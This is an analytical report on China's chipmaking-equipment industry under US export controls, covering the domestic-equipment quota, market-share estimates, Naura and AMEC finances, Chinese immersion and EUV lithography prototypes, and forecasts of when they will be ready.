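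YMTC lost American equipment and servicing in October 2022. CXMT, the other large Chinese memory maker, lost access to American equipment in January 2025 and has since become a "key incubator for domestic equipment companies", according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay on China's chip industry. Naura learned to make electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in Lam machines that Lam could no longer service, Reuters reported. The ban on servicing gave Naura a market for a hard-to-make component that fabs would otherwise have bought from Lam.

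American Affairs concludes that without American controls, Chinese fabs would have remained reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools. It says the controls, above all those of October 2022, "added rocket fuel" to the toolmakers' efforts. It quotes an industry insider who called the move from foreign to Chinese tools the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". CSIS disagrees with American Affairs much more about policy than about the facts. It accepts that the controls made both the government and the fabs keener on Chinese equipment, but argues that this enthusiasm is not enough to produce good machines.

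### Huawei, new funds and a quota

The controls also made Huawei an organiser of the drive. Until 2020 Huawei designed advanced chips and paid the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. American rules ended that arrangement, so Huawei had to find another way to get chips. By 2026 it was at the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies, along with some thirty organisations working on advanced lithography, according to American Affairs. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to be roughly 70 per cent self-sufficient by 2028.

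Huawei would have had little reason to take on this work if it could still have bought its chips from TSMC. Its new role is therefore a clearer effect of the controls than the state's plans or funds are. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the state planning agency support that role. The industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, worries that Huawei has too much influence, and SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's chips on machines working at the limits of their capability.

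The state has also kept raising money. A third Big Fund opened in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, though American Affairs says it has spent slowly because earlier corruption scandals made officials cautious. In late 2025 the planning agency launched a venture fund that may eventually mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan for chips, AI and other "hard tech", with a horizon of fifteen to twenty years. Officials were also preparing chip subsidies of up to 500 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Two of these sums are upper limits, and much of the money will go to things other than equipment, so adding them together would overstate the state's support for chipmaking equipment.

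By late 2025, according to Reuters, Beijing had also begun requiring companies seeking approval to build or expand a plant to show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment would be Chinese. The government has not published this rule. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they are more lenient when Chinese equipment is scarce and relax the requirement for advanced production lines. One of Reuters' sources said officials eventually want plants to use only Chinese equipment.

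TrendForce reported that the quota for mature processes may rise to around 70 per cent by 2027. YMTC is also aiming for 70 per cent, but its advanced memory still depends on foreign tools, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. The Next Web cites an estimate that the 50 per cent rule threatens $18 billion a year in American equipment sales. That estimate is too high, because it is nearly all that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earn in China.

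The quota complicates both sides' arguments. It leads fabs to choose Chinese suppliers even for equipment they could still buy freely abroad, which suggests that Beijing would pursue substitution under milder controls too. But if Beijing had to impose a quota three years after the controls of October 2022, many fabs must still have preferred foreign machines, and fear of losing access to them had not changed that.

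An essay in American Affairs predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could run with half its tools made in China "even without Chinese government support". The government already demands that share from most new fabs, so it will be almost impossible to tell how many would have reached it on their own.

### How much equipment Chinese fabs buy at home

Estimates of the Chinese-made share of equipment in Chinese fabs range from about a fifth to over a third, mainly because some measure spending and others count machines. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a report in a Korean electronics newspaper, gives both figures from the same Chinese research firm. In 2025 Chinese toolmakers received 23 per cent of the money that Chinese fabs spent on new equipment, and 35 per cent of the machines installed in those fabs were Chinese. The share of machines is higher because the fabs buy cheaper,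 simpler machines at home and expensive ones abroad.

The figure of 35 per cent for installed machines looks too high. It was 25 per cent in 2024, and most machines stay in a fab for many years. If a fifth of the machines in place at the end of 2025 were new and none of the old ones had left, Chinese companies would have had to make 75 per cent of the new machines to produce that rise. If those machines brought in only 23 per cent of the revenue, each cost on average about a tenth as much as a foreign one. That is possible if the count includes a lot of minor equipment, but then it is a poor measure of dependence on ASML or Lam.

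The spending figures are easier to check. SEMI, the industry's trade body, puts the Chinese equipment market at $49.3 billion in 2025, so 23 per cent would be about $11 billion. Naura and AMEC together had sales of roughly $7 billion that year, and several smaller companies could plausibly account for the rest.

A series from the research firm MIR, reported by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and relayed by the Chinese portal 凤凰网, goes back further. Chinese equipment makers' share of spending on front-end equipment, the machines that make the circuits on the wafer, rose from 10 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2025. Their share rose from 10 to 37 per cent in etching and from 23 to 30 per cent in cleaning. A CSIS paper gives a lower estimate for 2023, 9.6 per cent of all equipment bought in China, but also cites one of 15 per cent.

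Chinese toolmakers' share of worldwide sales is much smaller, since they sell mostly at home. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), an update from the same Georgetown centre, extends its series to 2025:

| Chinese share of world sales | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching and cleaning | under 3% | almost 9% | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 2% | 7% | 9.8% |
| Lithography | close to 0 | close to 0 | 0.2% |

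Chinese industry figures put the domestic share of lithography equipment at 18 per cent, according to TrendForce. That share is presumably based on the number of machines of every kind, including very simple ones, because it can't be a share of spending. If Chinese fabs bought a third of the world's lithography equipment, and Chinese toolmakers sold only to them, the toolmakers' 0.2 per cent of world sales would be about 0.6 per cent of the Chinese market.

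Procurement records show that state-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth around 850 million yuan, Reuters reported. That averages about 2 million yuan an order, or less than $300,000. An immersion machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of the orders must have been for parts or for small, simple machines.

Both Georgetown studies rely on sales that the companies reported to a market research firm. CSET explains that such data lag behind technical progress and leave out tools a company builds for its own use. The studies would therefore miss any lithography machine Huawei had built for its own fabs.

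### Sales at Naura and AMEC

The annual accounts of the two leading toolmakers go back to before the controls. Their revenue grew by the following amounts:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 50% | 22% | 49% | 60% | 52% | 50% | 35% | 31% |
| AMEC | 69% | 19% | 17% | 37% | 53% | 32% | 45% | 37% |

The table shows no jump in growth after the controls of October 2022. Naura grew at about the same rate in 2023 as in 2022, and AMEC grew more slowly. Growth at both companies picked up in 2021, just after SMIC went on the Entity List, but a worldwide chip shortage was leading fabs everywhere to expand that year. Quartr's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (688012) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) puts AMEC's annual growth at more than 35 per cent over thirteen years. As the table shows, that can only be an average, and AMEC's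 average since 2020 is only slightly higher, at about 40 per cent.

However, a steady growth rate does not prove that the controls had no effect. Companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. AMEC added about 3.3 billion yuan of sales in 2025, more than its entire revenue in 2020. Without the controls, its growth might have slowed years ago.

Naura's revenue reached 39.35 billion yuan in 2025, six and a half times its 2020 level, according to Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Not all of that revenue comes from chipmaking equipment, because Naura has also sold equipment for making solar cells and batteries. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reported in February that Naura had risen from eighth place among the world's toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind only ASML, Applied Materials,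 Lam and Tokyo Electron. It also cited brokers' forecasts that Naura's 2025 revenue would be at least 46.8 billion yuan, which turned out to be almost a fifth too high.

Profits have not kept up. Naura's net profit fell slightly in 2025 because it spent 47 per cent more on research and its gross margin shrank. An analyst said in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* that Chinese toolmakers are undercutting one another to win business that foreign suppliers used to have. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that revenue grew at nine of the ten listed toolmakers in the first half of 2026, but margins mostly did not improve. A closed market therefore doesn't guarantee a toolmaker enough profit to develop its next machine, though the state can make up the difference.

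In 2026 the AI boom became a third reason to buy Chinese equipment, alongside the controls and Beijing's quota. Chinese toolmakers have record orders that extend into 2027, largely because fabs are investing in memory and logic chips for AI, according to *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026). 이 reports that a worldwide shortage of foreign equipment has also sent more Chinese buyers to local suppliers. A Chinese fab that can't get an American etching machine for a year may buy one from AMEC regardless of what Congress does.

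### Imports and stockpiling

Foreign toolmakers' sales in China grew for years, which suggests that the controls did not simply drive Chinese fabs to local suppliers. The revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, according to CSIS. In 2024 China bought $38 billion of products from five leading foreign toolmakers, Caixin Global (2025) reported. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to Chinese customers that year, and most of its dry machines in both 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

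CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese fabs bought early because they expected stricter rules. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were still "digesting" the machines they had. Some of those machines were apparently waiting to be installed. A Lam executive described similar "inventory stocking" the following month.

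Stockpiling imported machines distorts the Chinese-made share of purchases. For example, Chinese fabs might need ten machines a year and normally buy two of them from Chinese companies. If they import four extra machines one year because they fear new rules, and four fewer the next, the Chinese share rises from 14 per cent to 33 per cent, even though Chinese toolmakers sell two machines in both years.

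This probably held the share down in 2023 and 2024, but it can't explain much of the rise in 2025. Total equipment spending in China was $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025, so imports did not collapse. In 2021 the Chinese market was worth about $30 billion. If MIR's shares held for the whole market, Chinese fabs' spending on foreign equipment rose from around $27 billion that year to $39 billion in 2025, even though foreign toolmakers' share fell from 90 to 79 per cent.

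Customs data are easy to misread too, because Applied, Lam and KLA now make much of their equipment in Singapore and Malaysia. China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by 34 per cent in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Yet the three companies earned about $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. Tom's Hardware reports that China imported $5.7 billion of equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia.

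Japanese toolmakers have recently lost more business in China than American ones. Five large Japanese suppliers together sold 12 per cent less there in the year to March 2026, their first decline, while the three American companies still increased their Chinese sales in early 2026, 凤凰网 reports. Competition from Chinese toolmakers is a likelier reason than fear of American controls, which gives Chinese fabs more reason to distrust American suppliers than Japanese ones. Some Japanese companies specialise in equipment that Chinese rivals can now make. China is already about 50 per cent self-sufficient in machines for cleaning wafers and removing resist, a market that Japanese companies used to dominate, according to analysts cited by Reuters.

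### Comparing China with a world without controls

All these figures come from a period when China faced export controls and its government was also determined to replace foreign equipment. Measuring how much the controls added would require a similar industry without them. CSIS offers solar cells and electric cars as comparisons. The United States did not restrict exports of either technology, yet China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them, and became a leader in electric cars. Tesla helped China's electric car industry by training Chinese suppliers and staff who later worked for its rivals.

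These cases show that Chinese companies can overtake foreign ones without an export ban, and that foreign companies' sales to China can help them do so. But solar equipment is much simpler than a lithography machine, and two successes are a selective sample. SMEE's record also suggests that a government can want its own industry for decades without getting one.

Comparing types of chipmaking equipment avoids some of these problems. Chinese toolmakers have gained almost nothing in lithography, which has faced some of the strictest controls for longest. If controls were the main cause of Chinese progress, the gains should have been largest where the controls were strictest. CSIS cites an analysis by Bernstein, an investment research firm, which found that the difficulty of the technology predicted China's progress better than the controls did. The controls may still have sped up work on lithography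 that is years from producing sales.

A better test would compare fabs that lost access to American equipment in 2022, such as YMTC, with Chinese fabs that kept it. If both groups had similar shares of Chinese equipment before 2022 and the first group's share then rose much faster, the controls would be the likely cause. National averages hide this difference because they combine the two groups. Beijing's quota has made the comparison harder since 2025 because it pushes both groups to buy Chinese equipment.

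Research spending is one measure of whether China has doubled or tripled its efforts, as Fouquet predicted. At the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, it grew very quickly both before and after the controls began, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. One possible explanation in the CSIS paper is that by 2022 the government and the fabs were already putting in nearly as much as the toolmakers could use. The paper also suggests that the later controls may even have slowed the toolmakers by cutting them off from American parts and experts. However, its data leave out SMEE and Huawei, which do not publish such figures and whose spending on lithography matters most to ASML.

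Lithography is also where Beijing's quota puts the least pressure on fabs, because officials relax it when no suitable Chinese machine exists. The MATCH Act would therefore change fabs' purchases most in lithography, and probably much less in etching or cleaning, where fabs already have local suppliers and a quota to meet.

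## How close China is to its own lithography machines

China began building immersion machines in 2026, but it planned to make only about five that year, and they depend on imported parts. Its EUV prototype has produced light but no chips. In most forecasts, China will have usable immersion machines of its own between 2028 and the late 2030s, and EUV machines after 2035. Fouquet's warning is therefore mainly about immersion machines, the type the MATCH Act would keep out of China.

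### Who is building immersion machines

SMEE has been trying to build lithography machines the longest. TrendForce reported in November 2025 that SMEE's most advanced machine in regular production is a dry one for 90-nanometre chips, and that it is developing an immersion model for 28-nanometre chips. The tightest wiring on 28-nanometre chips has a half-pitch of about 45 nanometres, which any good immersion machine can print in one exposure.

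Reports conflict about SMEE's immersion model, the SSA800. In late 2023 one of SMEE's shareholders said the company had developed a 28-nanometre machine, then withdrew the claim. In April 2026 Asia Times found that some Chinese media reported SMEE had sold about ten SSA800s, while others reported it was still testing the machine. In an August overview from Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* says no fab has put it to use.

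Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup founded in 2022, has got further. It is an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine in September 2025 and hoped to use it in production from 2027. The Financial Times compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008.

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. The next day, Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Aishengna, a state-owned firm that had taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Potkin's anonymous source said the machine needed more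 testing and was far from matching ASML's.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines. Reuters had said only that the company was expected to deliver them during the year, and Tom's Hardware still described them as due in August. By then nobody had shown a machine in public or disclosed its speed or overlay.

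Five machines are far from mass production, since ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year. But Aishengna needs to supply only China, which imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project. That is about 45 a year, so 20 machines in 2027 would be nearly half of what Chinese fabs used to import annually. If the machines worked well, the fabs could replace a good part of their imports within a few years.

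The timing gives some support to Fouquet's warning. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, two months after the Dutch government published its controls on immersion machines. SMEE's work began long before those controls, but the controls may explain why the state put a billion dollars into a new company and why SMIC agreed to test a Chinese machine.

In November 2026, SMEE displayed models of two of its simpler machines at an import fair in Shanghai. Both are dry machines, one using 248-nanometre light and the other 365-nanometre light. SMEE said that more than 90 per cent of their key components were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). It also said that its machines run more than 92 per cent of the time and have processed over 10 million wafers, but acknowledged that they are still catching up in overlay and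 speed.

Those figures are plausible but modest. A machine that handles 100 wafers an hour and runs 92 per cent of the time processes about 800,000 wafers a year, so a dozen would process about 10 million. SMEE has therefore learned to keep simple machines running in real fabs, which is useful experience for immersion lithography, although the MATCH Act debate is not about these simple machines.

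### The parts of an immersion machine

China seems to be furthest behind in the laser and the lens. An immersion machine needs an excimer laser, a gas laser that emits short pulses of deep ultraviolet light. Cymer, Gigaphoton and the American company Coherent hold more than 80 per cent of the market for 193-nanometre excimer lasers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). RSLaser, the Beijing company that might replace Cymer as a supplier, has a prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second, but it is meant for 90- and 65-nanometre machines and falls well short of what 28-nanometre immersion requires.

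A lens for an immersion machine is hard to make because it combines many large pieces of very pure glass, and each one distorts the image slightly if its shape is wrong by a few atoms. A Chinese commentator cited by Asia Times says SMEE's immersion machine still needs ZEISS lenses and Cymer lasers. Aishengna's machine may not, but Tom's Hardware reports that many of its critical components come from Japan, and that delays there have held output to about five machines in 2026.

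SMEE's figure of 90 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because of imported parts like these, even though SMEE was describing dry machines. If the other 10 per cent is the lens and the laser, a foreign government can still stop production.

The wafer stage carries the wafer under the lens, and it has to accelerate hard and then follow its path to within a nanometre or so. The same commentator says that a stage from the Chinese company U-Precision is accurate to about 1.5 nanometres, compared with 0.5 for ASML's. Because independent errors partly cancel, engineers combine them by adding their squares. A machine with an overall overlay of 2.5 nanometres and a stage error of 1.5 could therefore tolerate an error from everything else of:

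√(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2 nanometres

ASML's stage would leave about 2.4 nanometres. China's stage might therefore be good enough for a machine like the NXT:1980i, but not for the newer ASML models that need a Dutch licence because their overlay is 1.5 nanometres or better. The stage error alone would use up that whole allowance.

Alignment also depends on sensors that find marks on the wafer, and on software that corrects for heat and distortions in earlier layers. ASML has tuned this software on data from thousands of machines. Little is publicly known about Chinese companies' versions. The closest public figure is for a simpler machine, a 248-nanometre model for which SMEE won a government contract in December 2025. Its overlay of 15 nanometres is adequate for coarse layers but about six times too large for multi-patterning.

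The machine also needs other equipment and materials. Tokyo Electron had 89 per cent of the 2022 market for coater tracks, the machines that spread resist on the wafer and develop it after exposure. The Chinese company Kingsemi makes tracks for 28-nanometre chips. Resist could be a bigger problem, because Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for immersion resist, and the chairman of one of them thinks China is five years away from mass-producing its main advanced resists. Japan could therefore delay production at a fab that uses Chinese immersion machines by refusing to sell it resist.

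### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a secret EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory. Former ASML engineers finished building the prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The team made it much bigger to get more power after failing to match ASML's dimensions.

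The machine generates EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters published its account. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

The mirrors are the prototype's weakest part. An institute in Changchun got the machine working by finding a way to feed EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. ZEISS takes months to make each mirror, and China can't easily buy one because the ZEISS subsidiary that makes them works exclusively with ASML.

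The team has relied on foreign parts and experience. It salvages components from old ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. The prototype also contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, according to Reuters. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while cameras film their desks. Some of the former ASML engineers work under false names.

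The prototype is worrying for ASML because engineers who already know which approach works can skip years of failed experiments. But a factory cannot reproduce a machine built from salvaged parts, and China would need to make every important part itself before it could build dozens.

### The 15-watt light source

Langdao Silex, a startup founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai in October 2026. Staff at the stand said that 90 per cent of it was Chinese, that it could be used for exposure tests, and that mass production was three to five years away, according to 上观新闻's *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the company's product page lists a model with a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running, but EconoTimes could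 not confirm that this was the model on display.

The light source works like ASML's, firing a laser at tin to make a plasma. It is only one part of an EUV machine, and Langdao has not shown it printing a chip. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, named power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

How much the power matters follows from a short calculation. Resist needs a certain dose of light to react, here taken as 30 millijoules per square centimetre. A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of 707 square centimetres, so exposing all of it once takes:

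0.030 × 707 ≈ 21 joules

Only a small part of the source's light reaches the wafer, because *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) notes that every reflection absorbs a substantial fraction of it. If each surface reflects 70 per cent and the light bounces off eleven surfaces, including the mask, the share that arrives is 0.7¹¹, or about 2 per cent. That is an assumption, and the true share is probably smaller. It gives these exposure times:

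| Source | Power | Light at the wafer | Exposure time per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langdao, 2026 | 15 W | 0.3 W | 71 seconds |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 W | 2 W | 11 seconds |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 W | 5 W | 4 seconds |
| Round figure for a modern source | 500 W | 10 W | 2 seconds |
| ASML, 2026 | about 600 W | 12 W | just under 2 seconds |

*Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), a Hungarian report on Langdao, gives the figure for 2018. Tom's Hardware gives the figures for Harbin and for ASML's current light sources. ASML plans to go beyond 1,000 watts, according to *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source* (van Gerven, 2025).

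A fab's output would differ by less than the gap between 71 seconds and 2 implies, because ASML's NXE:3800E spends most of its time moving and aligning wafers. It processes about 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. If a Chinese machine matched it in everything but the light source, 15 watts would allow about 40 wafers an hour, or a little over 20 if only 1 per cent of the light arrived.

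No commercial chipmaker would choose such a machine over ASML's, but a government that wanted AI chips at any price might. At 30 wafers an hour, running 80 per cent of the time, one machine could do about 210,000 exposures a year, enough for roughly 10,000 wafers with 20 EUV layers each. Low power alone would therefore not stop China from making chips with EUV if it could build a good enough machine around the source.

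Langdao gets 15 watts of EUV light from 1,000 watts of laser power, so at the same ratio it would need about 40,000 watts of laser power to match ASML. It could also raise its output by getting more EUV light from each laser pulse. HardverFokusz.hu puts Langdao's conversion efficiency, the share of laser energy that becomes usable EUV light, at just over 2 per cent. According to Tom's Hardware, a commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent, and a group led by Lin Nan, a former ASML engineer, has reached 3.42 per cent with another type of laser.

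The Harbin group makes its plasma with a laser-assisted electrical discharge. This is simpler and cheaper than firing a powerful laser at tin droplets, but it may be a dead end for making chips. According to TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, the only EUV lithography machine with a discharge source went to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011, and ASML chose the droplet method because it gave much more power.

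Langdao's raw source power is about what the rest of the industry had in 2013. In February of that year, Gigaphoton announced a source with a peak output of 20 watts, according to *Gigaphoton hits 20W with EUV source* (2013). *EUV bet settled as source powers climb* (2015) reported that the company reached 140 watts two years later, but only by running the source half the time. EUV became commercially viable in 2018. If Langdao also took five years, it would reach that point in 2031, the late end of its own estimate. But in 2013 ASML already had EUV machines to put its sources in, and ZEISS was already making their mirrors.

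### From a prototype to a machine that runs all day

A machine that has worked once in a demonstration must repeat the task hundreds of thousands of times a year to be useful in a fab. Getting it to do that mostly means finding and removing small faults. In the note that Potkin quotes, JP Morgan analysts said the measures that count are yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

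Small error rates can ruin many chips because each chip has many layers. If a chip has 20 critical layers and a machine prints each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of the chips will have all 20 printed correctly. At 95 per cent a layer, only about 36 per cent will. Either machine could produce a flawless sample for an exhibition, so a sample doesn't show how reliable a machine is.

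The tin plasma in an EUV source also throws off debris that settles on the collector, the large mirror that gathers the light, and makes it less reflective. In *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022), Gigaphoton reported that its collector lost less than 0.15 per cent of its reflectivity per billion pulses at around 125 watts. At ASML's rate of 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take under six hours, so a mirror losing 0.15 per cent each time would lose nearly a fifth of its reflectivity in a month.

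By the same arithmetic, it would lose less than 3 per cent in a run of 100 hours. Langdao's 100-hour run is therefore weak evidence that its source could survive in a fab, where engineers want to change the collector as rarely as possible. A more powerful source also hits the tin harder, so the problem may get worse as Langdao raises its output.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chipmakers sold the first chips made with its EUV machines in 2019. For much of that time, its machines could print patterns, but not enough of them or not reliably enough. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that one of its directors described them as one team.

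Chinese toolmakers have had less of this help. AI Futures Project cites a Chinese chip executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had checked the domestic lithography machines but no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab. SMIC's trial of the Yuliangsheng machine is an important change because a large fab is now finding faults in a Chinese immersion machine. SMEE was unable to arrange such a trial for years.

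### The suspicion that an EUV machine had reached China

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that he feared one of their EUV machines was in China, according to 24matins' *La guerre des semi-conducteurs passe par ASML* (2026), a French article relaying a Bloomberg report. Administration officials said they had evidence of shipments of transport equipment and EUV-related components, but they had not published it or shown it to ASML.

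ASML denied shipping China any EUV machine or any component designed specifically for one (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). Fouquet also said that ASML's staff in China have no access to EUV technology, documents or training.

A complete ASML EUV machine is very unlikely to be in China. It would weigh about 180 tonnes, travel in large cargo planes and take a long time to install. An illegal sale would also have risked ASML's export licences, and with them billions of euros of legal sales in China. The company later accounted for its EUV machines in the list Fouquet described in November, and the Dutch authorities had found no grounds for enforcement by July.

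Reuters had reported six months earlier that the Shenzhen team was using components from old ASML machines and from second-hand dealers. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports of a Chinese prototype built around an intercepted Cymer light source. ASML's denial covers only what ASML shipped, so a supplier, a former customer or a dealer could have sold EUV parts to China without making the denial false. The American evidence could therefore be genuine even if no complete machine reached China.

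If so, officials who want to slow China's EUV programme should probably pay more attention to the trade in used parts. The MATCH Act mainly covers machines and servicing that companies supply openly, and a team that uses intermediaries to hide its purchases is already breaking the rules.

### When Chinese machines might be ready

Forecasters disagree by about a decade, partly because they are predicting different things. A prototype that makes a few working chips could come many years before a machine that a fab uses at scale. An immersion machine good enough for 28-nanometre chips could also come years before one that aligns a chip's layers accurately enough for 7-nanometre chips.

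The most detailed forecast is from the AI Futures Project, published in June 2026. The Swiss bank UBS was more optimistic about China's immersion machines, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The experts in the Korea Herald article *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) considered only EUV.

| Forecast | Immersion | EUV | What it predicts |
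|---|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | – | 2030 | Working chips from the prototype |
| Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | by 2030 | by 2030 | Immersion machines made entirely in China; EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use |
| Chinese commentator in Asia Times, April 2026 | around 2030 | – | A machine for 14-nanometre chips |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2032–2038 | 2037–2044 | Large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips with immersion, and of 5-nanometre chips with EUV |
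| UBS, September 2026 | 2028–2031 | unlikely before 2036 | High-volume production of the machines |
| Korean experts in Jo, October 2026 | – | doubtful before 2036 | A viable machine |

AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate China's progress. It judges that Yuliangsheng's machine in 2025 was about as good as ASML's in 2007. ASML took eight more years to release a machine suitable for 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC took another three to begin making those chips in volume. At the same pace, China would have such a machine in 2033 and begin volume production in 2036. The same method gives 2037 to 2039 for EUV.

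The group also compares whole industries. Companies took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to commercial 7-nanometre chips in 2018. The group adds 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 to get 2032, the earliest date in its range. For the latest date, 2038, it starts from SMEE's first 248-nanometre machine in 2011 and adds 27 years, the time from ASML's first such machine to the 7-nanometre chips.

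UBS puts China slightly further back, at about ASML's level in 2004, but expects Chinese immersion machines sooner. The most likely explanation is that UBS counts any immersion machine made in volume, while AI Futures Project is forecasting large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips. Both could be right if China makes many immersion machines by 2030 but their overlay stays too poor for advanced chips until several years later.

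China may also be able to move faster than ASML did. ASML released its better immersion machines when chipmakers were ready to pay for them, so part of those eight years was probably spent waiting for demand, whereas Chinese chipmakers want the machines now. Chinese engineers also know which designs succeeded, can study hundreds of ASML machines already in the country, and can hire people who helped build them. AI Futures Project adds that AI could speed up the software and simulation work, though experiments with real materials would still take time.

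Its reasons for expecting delay are also strong. ASML could buy from the world's best optics and laser companies, whereas China has to develop its suppliers at the same time as the machine. Chinese fabs have less experience at the frontier, so they may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer. A single missing input, such as the resist, could delay the whole project.

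Public announcements don't reliably show which side is right. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that China may be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also advises caution, noting that rumours of Chinese machines for 5-nanometre chips circulated for years and proved false.

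A ban on ASML's immersion machines would give Aishengna more customers, but it might not bring these dates forward. If Japan joined the ban and stopped supplying parts, the company might be unable to build even the 20 machines it plans for 2027. The MATCH Act would therefore be most likely to create the competitor Fouquet fears if it blocked ASML's machines but still let Chinese toolmakers buy foreign lasers and optics.

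## What the older machines let China make

Chinese fabs have used ASML's older immersion machines to make 7-nanometre phone chips since 2023, and in 2026 they are using them to make most of Huawei's AI chips. This is a problem for Fouquet's generation gap, which works only if machines ten years behind the frontier can't make the chips that governments want to deny China. China still makes far fewer of those chips than it wants. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and a shortage of memory probably limits its output more than lithography does.

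### How multi-patterning works

An immersion machine can't print parallel lines closer together than about 76 nanometres from centre to centre. The tightest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip has lines about half that distance apart.

In the simplest form of multi-patterning, the fab divides the lines between two masks. It prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard film under the resist, coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Each new line has to land exactly halfway between two of the first ones. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nanometres wide and the second exposure is 4 nanometres off, the gaps will be 16 and 24 nanometres.

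For the finest layers, fabs use a method in which the first lines fix the position of all the others:

1. The fab prints widely spaced lines and etches them into a temporary film.
2. It deposits a thin, even coating over the tops and sides of the lines.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the coating from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides.
4. It dissolves the original lines, so that two thin walls remain where each line stood.
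5. It uses the walls as a mask to etch the layer below, which now has twice as many lines.
6. It prints one or more further patterns to cut the long lines into separate wires.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the walls doubles the number of lines again. Engineers call the two versions self-aligned double and quadruple patterning. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC exposes layers up to four times, but self-aligned quadruple patterning produces four lines from a single exposure. The additional exposures are for the cuts, which still need good overlay.

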